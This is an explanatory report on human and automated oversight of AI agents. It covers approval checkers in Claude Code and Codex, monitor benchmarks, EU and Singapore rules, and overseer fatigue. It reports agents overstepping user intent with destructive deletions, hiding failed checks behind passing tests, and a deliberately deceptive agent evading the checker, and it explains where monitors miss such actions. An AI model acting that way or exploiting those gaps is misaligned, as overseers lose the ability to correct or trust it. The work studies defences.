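| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

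The accuracy gain was two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either record, but rejected two fewer right answers with the new one. The time saved could be due to chance (95% interval −1.54 to 0.12). The new record probably made people more confident in their mistakes, but the size of that effect is uncertain (95% interval 0.01 to 1.88).

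The green ticks beside requirements may have contributed. The researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Participants could also search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the new record's benefit.

Other studies have had more encouraging results. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 people review finished runs that contained errors in either the prompt or the agent's work. People understood the runs better and detected more errors with an interactive graph of the agent's workflow than without one. They succeeded mainly when they cross-checked several sources of evidence. This is consistent with the poor result for the flowchart, because a graph can be better than no graph but worse than a list of requirements.

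In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people found 2.12 problems per session with an interface that let them inspect the agent's steps and 1.75 without it. Their success rates were nearly the same, at 53% and 50%. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a larger benefit for the easier job of finding out what an agent did, rather than judging whether it should have done it. Eight people answered factual questions about agents' records in 90 seconds instead of 145, and got 93% right instead of 80%.

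### Choices the user never heard about

An agent's report can be accurate and still leave out an important choice, such as the decision to estimate a price. The benchmark AgentMonBench tests whether a monitor can bring such choices to the user's attention. The monitor is an AI model that reads the agent's work or the record of its run. One part of the benchmark is the 100 coding sessions in which Sun and colleagues had eight models look for decisions worth checking.

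Those sessions make up the FeedbackTrace part. The other two parts also have 100 examples each. For SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a program's description, though the program still followed them. The monitor has to find the important behaviour that the description no longer mentions. For SilentSwap, they made five changes to each program so that it departed from its description but still passed its existing tests.

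Sun and colleagues also tried organising the evidence before giving it to the monitor. For a coding session, their method groups each request with the agent's actions and reported result, and keeps links to the original record. The table gives the highest score among the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Part | What the monitor has to identify | Original material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
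| SpecGAP | Important behaviour missing from the description | 0.494 | 0.558 |
| SilentSwap | How the program departs from its description | 0.690 | 0.730 |
| FeedbackTrace | The decision the user later objected to | 0.513 | 0.518 |

Two other AI models judged these answers, so the scores are approximate. The SilentSwap benchmark shows that a program can pass its tests and still break its written requirements. It doesn't show how often tests miss errors, because Sun and colleagues kept only changes that the existing tests missed.

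Longer records made the task harder. In the shortest third of the FeedbackTrace sessions, three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence 67% of the time on average, compared with 42% in the longest third. Organising the evidence raised the figure for the longest sessions to 53%.

A monitor that flags too many decisions also wastes the reviewer's attention. In a separate test, the researchers mixed 50 sessions containing a decision the user should hear about with 50 that contained none. With organised evidence, the model GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the first group and 16% of the second. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%, so its warnings were little help in finding the sessions that needed attention. Even GLM-5.3 would raise many false alarms if important decisions were rare. If one session in ten contained such a decision, only about 27% of its warnings would be correct.

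Adding more evidence to a record won't fix failures to interpret the evidence already available. In all the FeedbackTrace failures that researchers examined for three models, the model had the relevant evidence in view but didn't pick out the right decision or explain it fully. In five tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*, some programmers produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it.

Sun and colleagues also built the method into a review step for Codex, and ran five research tasks once with it and once without. In one task, Codex could improve a classifier by training it on extra data. Without the review step, Codex reported an improvement from 71.67% to 75%. With the step, it found that eight of the 80 extra training examples came from the data used to measure the result, told the user, and kept the original version. In another task, all four checks of an online service passed because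 the software had reused a stored response. Only with the review step did Codex disclose that it had made no live request. The researchers chose these cases for their known problems and ran each version once, so the results show how such a step can help, but not how often.

### What a review record should show

These results suggest that an agent's record of its work should be organized around what the user asked for, rather than list everything the agent did. The table shows how this would look for the shop's refund report.

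| Item | In the refund report | Tested with human reviewers? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | "Match every March refund to a payment: met, not met or unknown" | Yes, at Microsoft, together with assumptions and links. Reviewers were somewhat faster but caught no more errors |
| Assumptions | "Treated two equal refunds on one day as a duplicate" | Only as part of the same design |
| Evidence for each claim | A link from each total to the payments behind it | Yes, as part of the same design. Other studies of inspectable steps had better results, but didn't test this item alone |
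| What the agent did not do | "Did not check 31 March, because the bank file ends on the 30th" | Only in part. The Microsoft design marked requirements as unknown, but didn't list every skipped check or unused source |

The Microsoft design combined several changes, so the study can't show which of them saved time or raised confidence. Participants said they valued the assumptions, and several wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find.

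The shop could tick only the requirements that software outside the agent has checked, for example by comparing the number of refunds in the report with the number in the database. It could label the rest "reported by the agent". The record could also list which requirements each passed test covers and which it doesn't, as Dissanayake and colleagues suggest. None of these studies tested either idea.

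The manager could also pick her own test case before she opens the record, such as a customer who received two genuine refunds of the same amount on the same day. If the report counts only one, she has found the faulty assumption without reading 900 tool calls.

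## Can an automated checker do part of the human's job?

An automated checker can take over most routine approvals, because it stops far more of the clearly dangerous actions than people do when they answer one approval prompt after another. It is weaker at judging whether the user wanted an action. People still need to review the actions that could do the most damage.

### How auto mode handles an action

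In Claude Code's auto mode, a checker answers most of the approval prompts a user would otherwise see. Suppose the shop's developer asks Claude Code to "clean up the old test orders". The agent reads some files, edits a script in the project folder, then proposes a command that would delete orders from the live database.

Anthropic's *permission modes* describes the fixed order in which the harness decides about each step. The harness first applies the user's rules to allow, refuse or ask about particular actions. It ignores very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they would let commands bypass the checker. Next it allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder. Everything else, including the delete command, goes to the checker.

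The checker is a second Claude model. It reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls except simple lookups. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness removes the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to talk the checker into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls so hostile text in a file or web page can't reach the checker.

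The check has two stages. A quick filter gives a one-word answer and leans toward blocking. If it blocks, the model considers the same material again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

By default the checker blocks actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage, releases to live systems, and merging code that no human has approved. It should block the developer's delete command too, since "clean up" doesn't clearly authorise deleting live orders. To lift the block, the developer has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, so replying "you can delete things" wouldn't be enough. The approval normally covers only that one action. Anthropic designed the checker never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even at the user's request. To do that,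 the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path rather than a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness returns to approval prompts, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. These limits matter because the checker could miss a harmful action on each new attempt. If it had an independent 11% chance of missing each harmful attempt, the chance of at least one miss would be 1 − 0.89³ ≈ 30% after three attempts and about 90% after twenty.

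The checker also reviews tasks that one agent delegates to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions as if a user had written them, so a check inside the second agent could mistake a request that came only from the first agent for one from the user.

### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to skipping all permission checks but still recommended isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to timwei's Chinese-language beginners' guide, *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (2026), an update on 25 September extended the default to all plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the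 following week, again for Pro, Max and Team.

Within seven months, a feature for people who wanted to skip approvals had become the default, with some exceptions. For example, in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, sessions still start with manual approval unless someone changes the setting.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach, and it has to ask before it goes beyond those limits. Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes who reviews the request but gives the original agent no new permissions.

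| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker reviews | Actions that neither the user's rules nor the list of safe actions settle | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and other actions that would need a person's approval |
| What it reads | The user's messages and most tool calls, without results | Messages, relevant tool calls and their results |
| What happens after repeated blocks | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, the harness stops the agent's turn |

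What the checker reads would have mattered in the burnt van case. The agent's command matched 1,912 orders instead of 412, but that number would appear only in a query result. Auto-review's checker could compare the two figures. Auto mode's checker would see only a command that selects orders by date and a message about a fire, unless a developer had set the harness to pass the count along. But a checker that reads results can also read text planted there by an attacker.

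*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 actions inside OpenAI to illustrate how an automated checker reduces interruptions. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of the actions. The checker reviewed the other 720, each of which would have interrupted a person under manual approval. It approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

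These figures measure convenience, since nobody reports how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. To test safety, Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases in which an agent oversteps its task, and the checker refused 90.3% of them. They warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its intent. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, which the checker does not monitor.

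### What the checker misses

In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The checker let about nine of them (17%) through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The first-stage filter alone would have missed only 6.6%, so the second stage reduced false alarms but also let more real problems through.

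In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the checker took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) likewise lists deciding what counts as a user's authorisation among the main problems in building such a checker.

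Anthropic reports that the checker's miss rate in outside adversarial testing by Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hostile content could turn an agent against its user, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But without the checker, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the checker had almost nothing left to catch. The 720 attempts were also ten tries at each of 72 scenarios, and if tries at the same scenario succeed or fail together, the 3/n upper bound on the success rate is about 4% rather than 0.4%. Anthropic commissioned the test, and Willison wants more independent confirmation before accepting that the problem is solved.

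False alarms make it hard to judge a checker by how often it blocks actions. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* treats as evidence that the checker is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10). Somebody would have to review the blocked actions to know how many were dangerous.

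### The production comparison

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only those from account holders who had agreed to the use of their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

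At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level tested. This evidence is useful because it comes from real work, but it doesn't show that auto mode cut serious harm by more than half.

One reason is that the safety systems may flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode has 100,000 sessions, that 63 in each contain serious harm, and that the systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 sessions in total under manual approval and 2,625 under auto mode, the harmful shares are 63/1,000 = 6.3% and 63/2,625 = 2.4%, although the two modes are equally dangerous. If they instead flagged fewer harmless sessions under auto mode, the comparison would hide part of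 auto mode's advantage. Checking for either effect would require the share of all sessions that contain serious harm, but Anthropic gives only the share among flagged sessions.

The users also differed. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so the people who had turned it on may have been more experienced or may have used it for safer jobs. Someone working on a live database, where an error is most likely to reach a severity of 7, had good reason to keep manual approval.

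Finally, a model graded whether the user had asked for each action, which is what the checker most often gets wrong. If the grader also treats "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite history, the 2.4% leaves out the checker's mistake. Having people grade a sample of the sessions would show how often this happened. Assigning the two modes at random would control for differences between users.

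### What the human added

The experiment with 1,053 testers allows a cleaner comparison because the testers and the checker judged the same commands. The testers refused only 6 commands that the checker allowed, so together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the checker alone.

People refused 14.6% of the commands the checker blocked, but only 5.2% of the 116 it wrongly allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the checker's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of 6. Presumably both missed some commands because they looked harmless.

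Suppose again that 0.1% of the shop's database commands are harmful and that each harmful one costs $50,000. If a checker stops 89% of the harmful commands, about 0.011% of the commands that remain are harmful. A clerk who catches 5% of those prevents an average loss of about $0.28 per review, while a review costs $5.60, including the cost of wrongly refusing good commands. A clerk who catches 80% prevents only about $4.40, so under the earlier decision rule neither clerk is worth consulting. If a harmful command would cost $500,000, the better clerk prevents about $44 per review and is well worth consulting, but the weaker one still isn't.

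Expert reviewers might add more than the testers did. A developer who knows that a table holds live orders can recognise a danger that isn't visible in the command. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits a checker with a long list of dangerous actions. The user has information about their own intent that the checker lacks. In Anthropic's 52 real cases, an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The checker would have let about nine of them through.

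Expertise doesn't guarantee independent judgement, however. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work through a statistical problem with an AI coding agent. For each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Since both options were defensible, following the agent wasn't an error, and the trial doesn't show how many dangerous commands experts would miss. But it suggests that an expert who has worked with an agent for hours is a less independent check on it than a colleague who is new to the case.

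### Combining human and AI judgement

If people and AI make different mistakes, a system that picks the right judge for each case should be more accurate than either alone. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in May with more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). The questions covered general knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and spotting deception. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

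The simplest combination used the model's answer unless the model was unsure, in which case it used the people's answer. Some versions switched only if the people were also confident. The combination got 69.3% of questions right, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between their answers would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The model's confidence also gave little indication of which questions those were. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A shop that sends its clerks only the cases where the checker reports low confidence would have the same problem, because the checker may report high confidence on the refunds it gets wrong.

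Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. People mostly used this help to agree with the model. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

The result may not apply widely, because the participants were members of the public, who can't be expected to answer graduate-level science questions, and the researchers tested only one small model. People and the model did have different strengths in the deception tasks, where people were better at spotting manipulation and the model was better at spotting technical threats. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a more favourable result for fact-checking. Combining human and AI ratings based on confidence, and giving the human raters AI assistance, worked better than either people or AI alone. Assistance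 by itself didn't make the raters better than the model, so the method of dividing the cases made the difference there too.

### Dividing the work

The best argument for a checker is that, unlike the testers, it doesn't get worse as prompts accumulate. It can examine every command at any hour, and people can spend the time it saves on plans and hard cases, which they seem to scrutinise more. Anthropic's own Claude Code team works this way. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that the team looks for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or reversed changes. That target can miss silent defects, which cause neither until somebody discovers them.

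However, a checker can miss the same mistakes as the agent. By default a Claude model checks Claude's actions, and in Codex one OpenAI model checks another. Hiding the agent's explanations from the checker prevents the agent from persuading it, but two models with similar training may still misread an instruction in the same way. Suppose a checker stops none of the mistakes that come from a shared misreading and 90% of the rest. If a fifth of the mistakes come from shared misreadings, the checker stops 0.8 × 90% = 72% of all mistakes. Using a model from another company might help, although these studies didn't measure by how much. A tester who writes the test cases with the same model would probably overlook the problem.

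A checker also can't enforce wishes that nobody has stated. The manager may want to keep the old test orders because an auditor is coming on Monday. If she tells the agent this, auto mode's checker treats her words as a reason to block the deletion. But the checker relies on rereading the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost when the harness shortens older messages, as happened in the OpenClaw incident. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions, so she has fewer chances to mention the auditor.

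Making auto mode the default also shifts responsibility. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) describes turning the feature on months earlier and accepting that if it went wrong, "that was on me". The default also covers people who made no such choice. Anthropic now decides what the checker blocks unless users specify otherwise, and users can't change how many blocked actions it takes for the prompts to return. Yet Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, and a user who loses a database bears the loss. Inside Anthropic, the rule is "You land it, you own it", so the person who merges a change is responsible for it, regardless of who or what reviewed it.

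Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. In March it wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. Instead of relying on its developer to remember this, the shop can use a rule that always requires a person's approval for commands on the live database. The rule applies before the checker does, so those commands reach a person even in auto mode, provided the rule matches every form in which the agent might write them.

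## What must the organisation running an agent do after launch?

An organisation running an agent has to keep monitoring it, put people with enough skill, time and authority in charge of it, and check that those people still catch its mistakes. EU law will require the first two for high-risk uses from December 2027. It sets no minimum share of mistakes that those people must catch, so the organisation has to measure how many they do.

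### Duties under the EU AI Act

The oversight duties in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, apply only to high-risk systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and AI in certain products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The shop's refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk, but an agent that ranked the shop's job applicants would be. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it, and a shop that builds and uses its own hiring agent is both.

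The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and halt the system in a safe state. In the terms used by Sterz and colleagues, these requirements cover causal power and epistemic access well, but they barely cover attention and do not cover whether the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

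*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. Awareness may not help much either. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues had a written warning about the supplied checks but still left most of the silent defects in place.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend it and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months,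 or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months may be too short, because a rejected applicant might not learn until eight months later that the agent ignored her foreign degree, and by then the deployer might have deleted the logs.

The provider has to keep monitoring the system for as long as it exists. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data, including data on interactions with other AI systems where relevant. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, this lets providers learn from real use and correct problems in time. Much of the data has to come from deployers, and complaints alone aren't enough, because the provider can't judge how serious forty complaints are without knowing whether the agent ranked 400 applicants or 40,000.

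How detailed an agent's records must be is still in dispute. *Article 14 at runtime* calls for a recorded decision and reason for every consequential action, but reports that deployers are unsure whether assessors will want evidence for each action, each session or each day. Even a complete record doesn't replace a justification of the agent's permissions. If a refund agent exported customer data, for example, a perfect log of the export wouldn't show why the agent had been able to do it.

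### Which dates apply

As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties were due to start.

| Duty | Original start | Position after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26 for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Start on 2 December 2027 |
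| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Start on 2 August 2028 |
| Article 72, monitoring by the provider | 2 August 2026 | Date unchanged, but little to apply to yet |
| Article 4, AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | In force, but weaker |

Article 72 is in a chapter that the amendment didn't postpone, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August. But it requires providers to check compliance with rules that don't apply yet, and the amendment also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

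Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start remain exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A provider could therefore launch a hiring agent in November 2027 and avoid the new duties by leaving its design unchanged, even if an update would make it safer. The scope of the exemption will depend largely on whether a new model or tool counts as a significant change.

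The refund agent does fall under the AI literacy duty, which covers all AI systems. Companies once had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. The amendment left most transparency duties in place, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that these generally apply from 2 August 2026. They include making sure customers can tell that they are dealing with an AI.

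### Singapore's advice on watching the overseers

Singapore's government launched a framework specifically for AI agents in January, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from its digital ministry, MDDI. IMDA, the state agency responsible for digital industries, drew on feedback from more than 60 companies for the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

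IMDA's framework recommends regularly auditing the human reviewers as well as the agent. Organisations should track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean reviewers are approving requests without checking them properly, and short response times may mean they are tired or trust the agent too much. The framework also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

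These figures are easy to collect, but the override rate, like the approval rate, is a poor measure of the catch rate. Two clerks might each wrongly refuse 3% of good commands, while one catches 80% of harmful commands and the other catches 13.6%. If 0.1% of commands are harmful, the shop would need about half a million decisions from each clerk to have even a 50% chance of telling them apart by override rate.

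Changes in one clerk's figures are more informative. If her refusals fall from 30 per thousand to 5 while the agent and its work stay the same, the way she reviews has probably changed. If she starts taking four seconds to approve requests that take 20 seconds to read, the problem is clear without statistics.

IMDA recommends refusing an agent's action by default when the approval system fails or no reviewer is reachable. Serious alerts should pause the agent until a person has looked at them, while minor ones can wait for a scheduled review. Organisations should review changes to the agent in proportion to their risk, so a small prompt change gets a lighter check than a new model. They should also make sure nobody can delete records of failures.

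The framework also advises keeping approval requests short and adding useful details such as the risk. The shop shouldn't make them too short, since people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues caught fewer unsafe requests when they saw only a short description.

One of the framework's case studies shows how a company can decide where its reviewers' attention is most needed. Dayos, a company that automates business software, sorted its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of the requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent isn't used for the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A reviewer audits a sample of the automated cases every two weeks. The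 case study reports savings on software licences but no error rates, so it shows that the division is workable but doesn't establish that it is safe.

### Access before release in the United States

The US approach concentrates on the model before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In the formula S = (M, H, E, U), this checks M, the model. It wouldn't show whether a shop had given the model a payment tool and assigned an exhausted clerk to oversee it.

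In the same month, the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. This gives developers a strong reason to cooperate, but it provides no guidance for companies on how to oversee the agents they run.

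In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still only a proposal and places no duties on anyone.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

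In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, such as those that score a defendant's risk of reoffending. He found that the policies assume people can do this job, while the evidence suggests they can't. He argues that the requirement then gives a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a flawed system by pointing to the human who is supposed to correct it, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility when that person fails. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

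One reply is that the AI Act requires oversight in addition to a sound system. High-risk systems must also meet requirements such as accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal with the risks that remain. A second reply is that people's performance depends on how they work. The improvement that Hossain and colleagues found came from changing only the screen.

Neither reply fully answers Green, because a company can meet a requirement to have an overseer without knowing whether the overseer catches anything. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies show that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports their form of oversight, then submit both claims to democratic review. The pre-launch review would then cover the overseers too. The shop could adopt part of this by testing its clerks on a set of harmful requests before launch. If they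 caught only 14%, it would have to reduce the agent's permissions instead of counting the clerks as a safeguard.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the human nearest a technology takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of the paper's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed, but it was stuck open. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the panel did not directly show the valve's position.

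A shop clerk could end up in the same position if she approved "Mark the 412 parcels lost in the van fire" on a screen that didn't show that the command matched 1,912 orders. Her name would be in the log as the person who approved it.

Still, naming a responsible person gives somebody a reason to check and gives customers someone to turn to. Anthropic's "You land it, you own it" rule relies on this. Such a rule is fairest when the owner can inspect the work and refuse it. Article 26 helps by making the organisation responsible for the overseer's training, authority and support, so an investigator can ask what the shop gave the clerk before asking what she did wrong. To answer, the shop would need records of the screen she saw, her workload that day and the limits of her authority.

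### Does overseeing wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to an agent get less practice at it, lose track of details and come to trust the agent too readily, which leaves them with less of the skill and attention that oversight needs. This extends Bainbridge's irony from a single takeover to the decline of a person's abilities over months and years.

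They also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Suppose an agent can present a faulty plan plainly or with a confident summary. In this example, with invented numbers, an alert clerk approves 20% of the plain versions and 22% of the confident ones, while a tired clerk approves 60% and 90%. If the developer counts every approval as a success, the tired clerk's decisions give the confident style a 30-point advantage, even though the plans are equally bad. Training on those decisions would make the next agent better at getting approval from tired people.

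IMDA recommends feeding what monitoring finds back into training data, and one of its case studies describes a recruitment company where users' overrides can help refine the agents. This is good advice as long as the people overseeing the agent are paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues say developers should check approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality before relying on them in training.

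The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths, and the doctors used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

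| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). There was still a fall after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. One would expect this result if the doctors had come to rely on the tool to show them where to look.

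But the study had no group of doctors who never got the tool, so something else may have changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before the tool was introduced. Since trials have generally found that such tools raise detection, this suggests the patients or working conditions had changed. The study also covered only three months of use, so it can't show whether the effect would grow or fade.

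These doctors were also doing the work themselves, sometimes with help, rather than overseeing an agent. The study supports the claim that people can lose a skill when a machine does that work for them, but it doesn't test whether approving an agent's actions makes people worse at approving them. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper with no experiment of its own, and some of its claims have much more support than others.

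| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People miss rare dangers among routine requests | Experiments with approval prompts and visual search | Shown |
| Regular help from AI can weaken people's unaided work | The colonoscopy study and early studies of other tasks | Suggested, size uncertain |
| Months of overseeing agents make people worse overseers | Developers' own reports, and findings from older automation | Plausible, not measured directly |
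| Careless approvals train agents to exploit careless approval | Separate findings that people prefer flattering models and that agents sometimes hide failures | Conjecture |

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts while the person tries to follow a long plan. The evidence on adaptation is mixed. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues seemed to benefit from feedback but not from experience with AI agents. But people who approve agents' actions often never learn which approvals were wrong.

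Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs help, but point out that no screen can restore the attention of someone who has been approving requests all day. Developers may eventually make agents so well aligned with people's wishes that the agents no longer need oversight. But training on human preferences depends on people who judge well, so careless approval would weaken this solution too.

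### Staffing the work

The remedies follow fairly directly from the problem, but most have no test on people who oversee agents.

| Remedy | Support from other fields | Tested with agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Airport screening and visual search | As a way to measure people, but not to improve them |
| Rotation and breaks | Research on attention, and rules for airport screeners | No |
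| Practice without AI | The colonoscopy study suggests a need for it | No |
| An overseer who doesn't benefit from approval | General evidence that incentives affect judgement | No |
| Authority to stop the agent | Long-standing practice in dangerous industries | Incidents show the harm when stopping fails, but no trial measures the benefit |

The organisation should start with planted errors, such as fake dangerous commands that never run, because they directly measure how often human overseers catch errors and so show whether the other remedies are working. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training.

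A few planted errors aren't enough to judge one person. If a clerk catches 6 out of 10, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%, but at four planted errors per clerk a week, reaching 100 takes nearly six months. Ten clerks together would reach 100 in under three weeks, so an organisation can assess its team long before it can assess individuals.

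Airports have the most experience with this method. They project fake weapons into X-ray images, but a good score on those images doesn't mean that the whole checkpoint works. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got fake explosives or weapons past US airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although American checkpoints had used projected images for years. The testers were also testing body scanners and hand searches. In one case, an officer searched a tester after an alarm went off but missed the fake explosive taped to his back. The clearest evidence that planting improves detection still comes from laboratory studies such as the one by Becker and colleagues.

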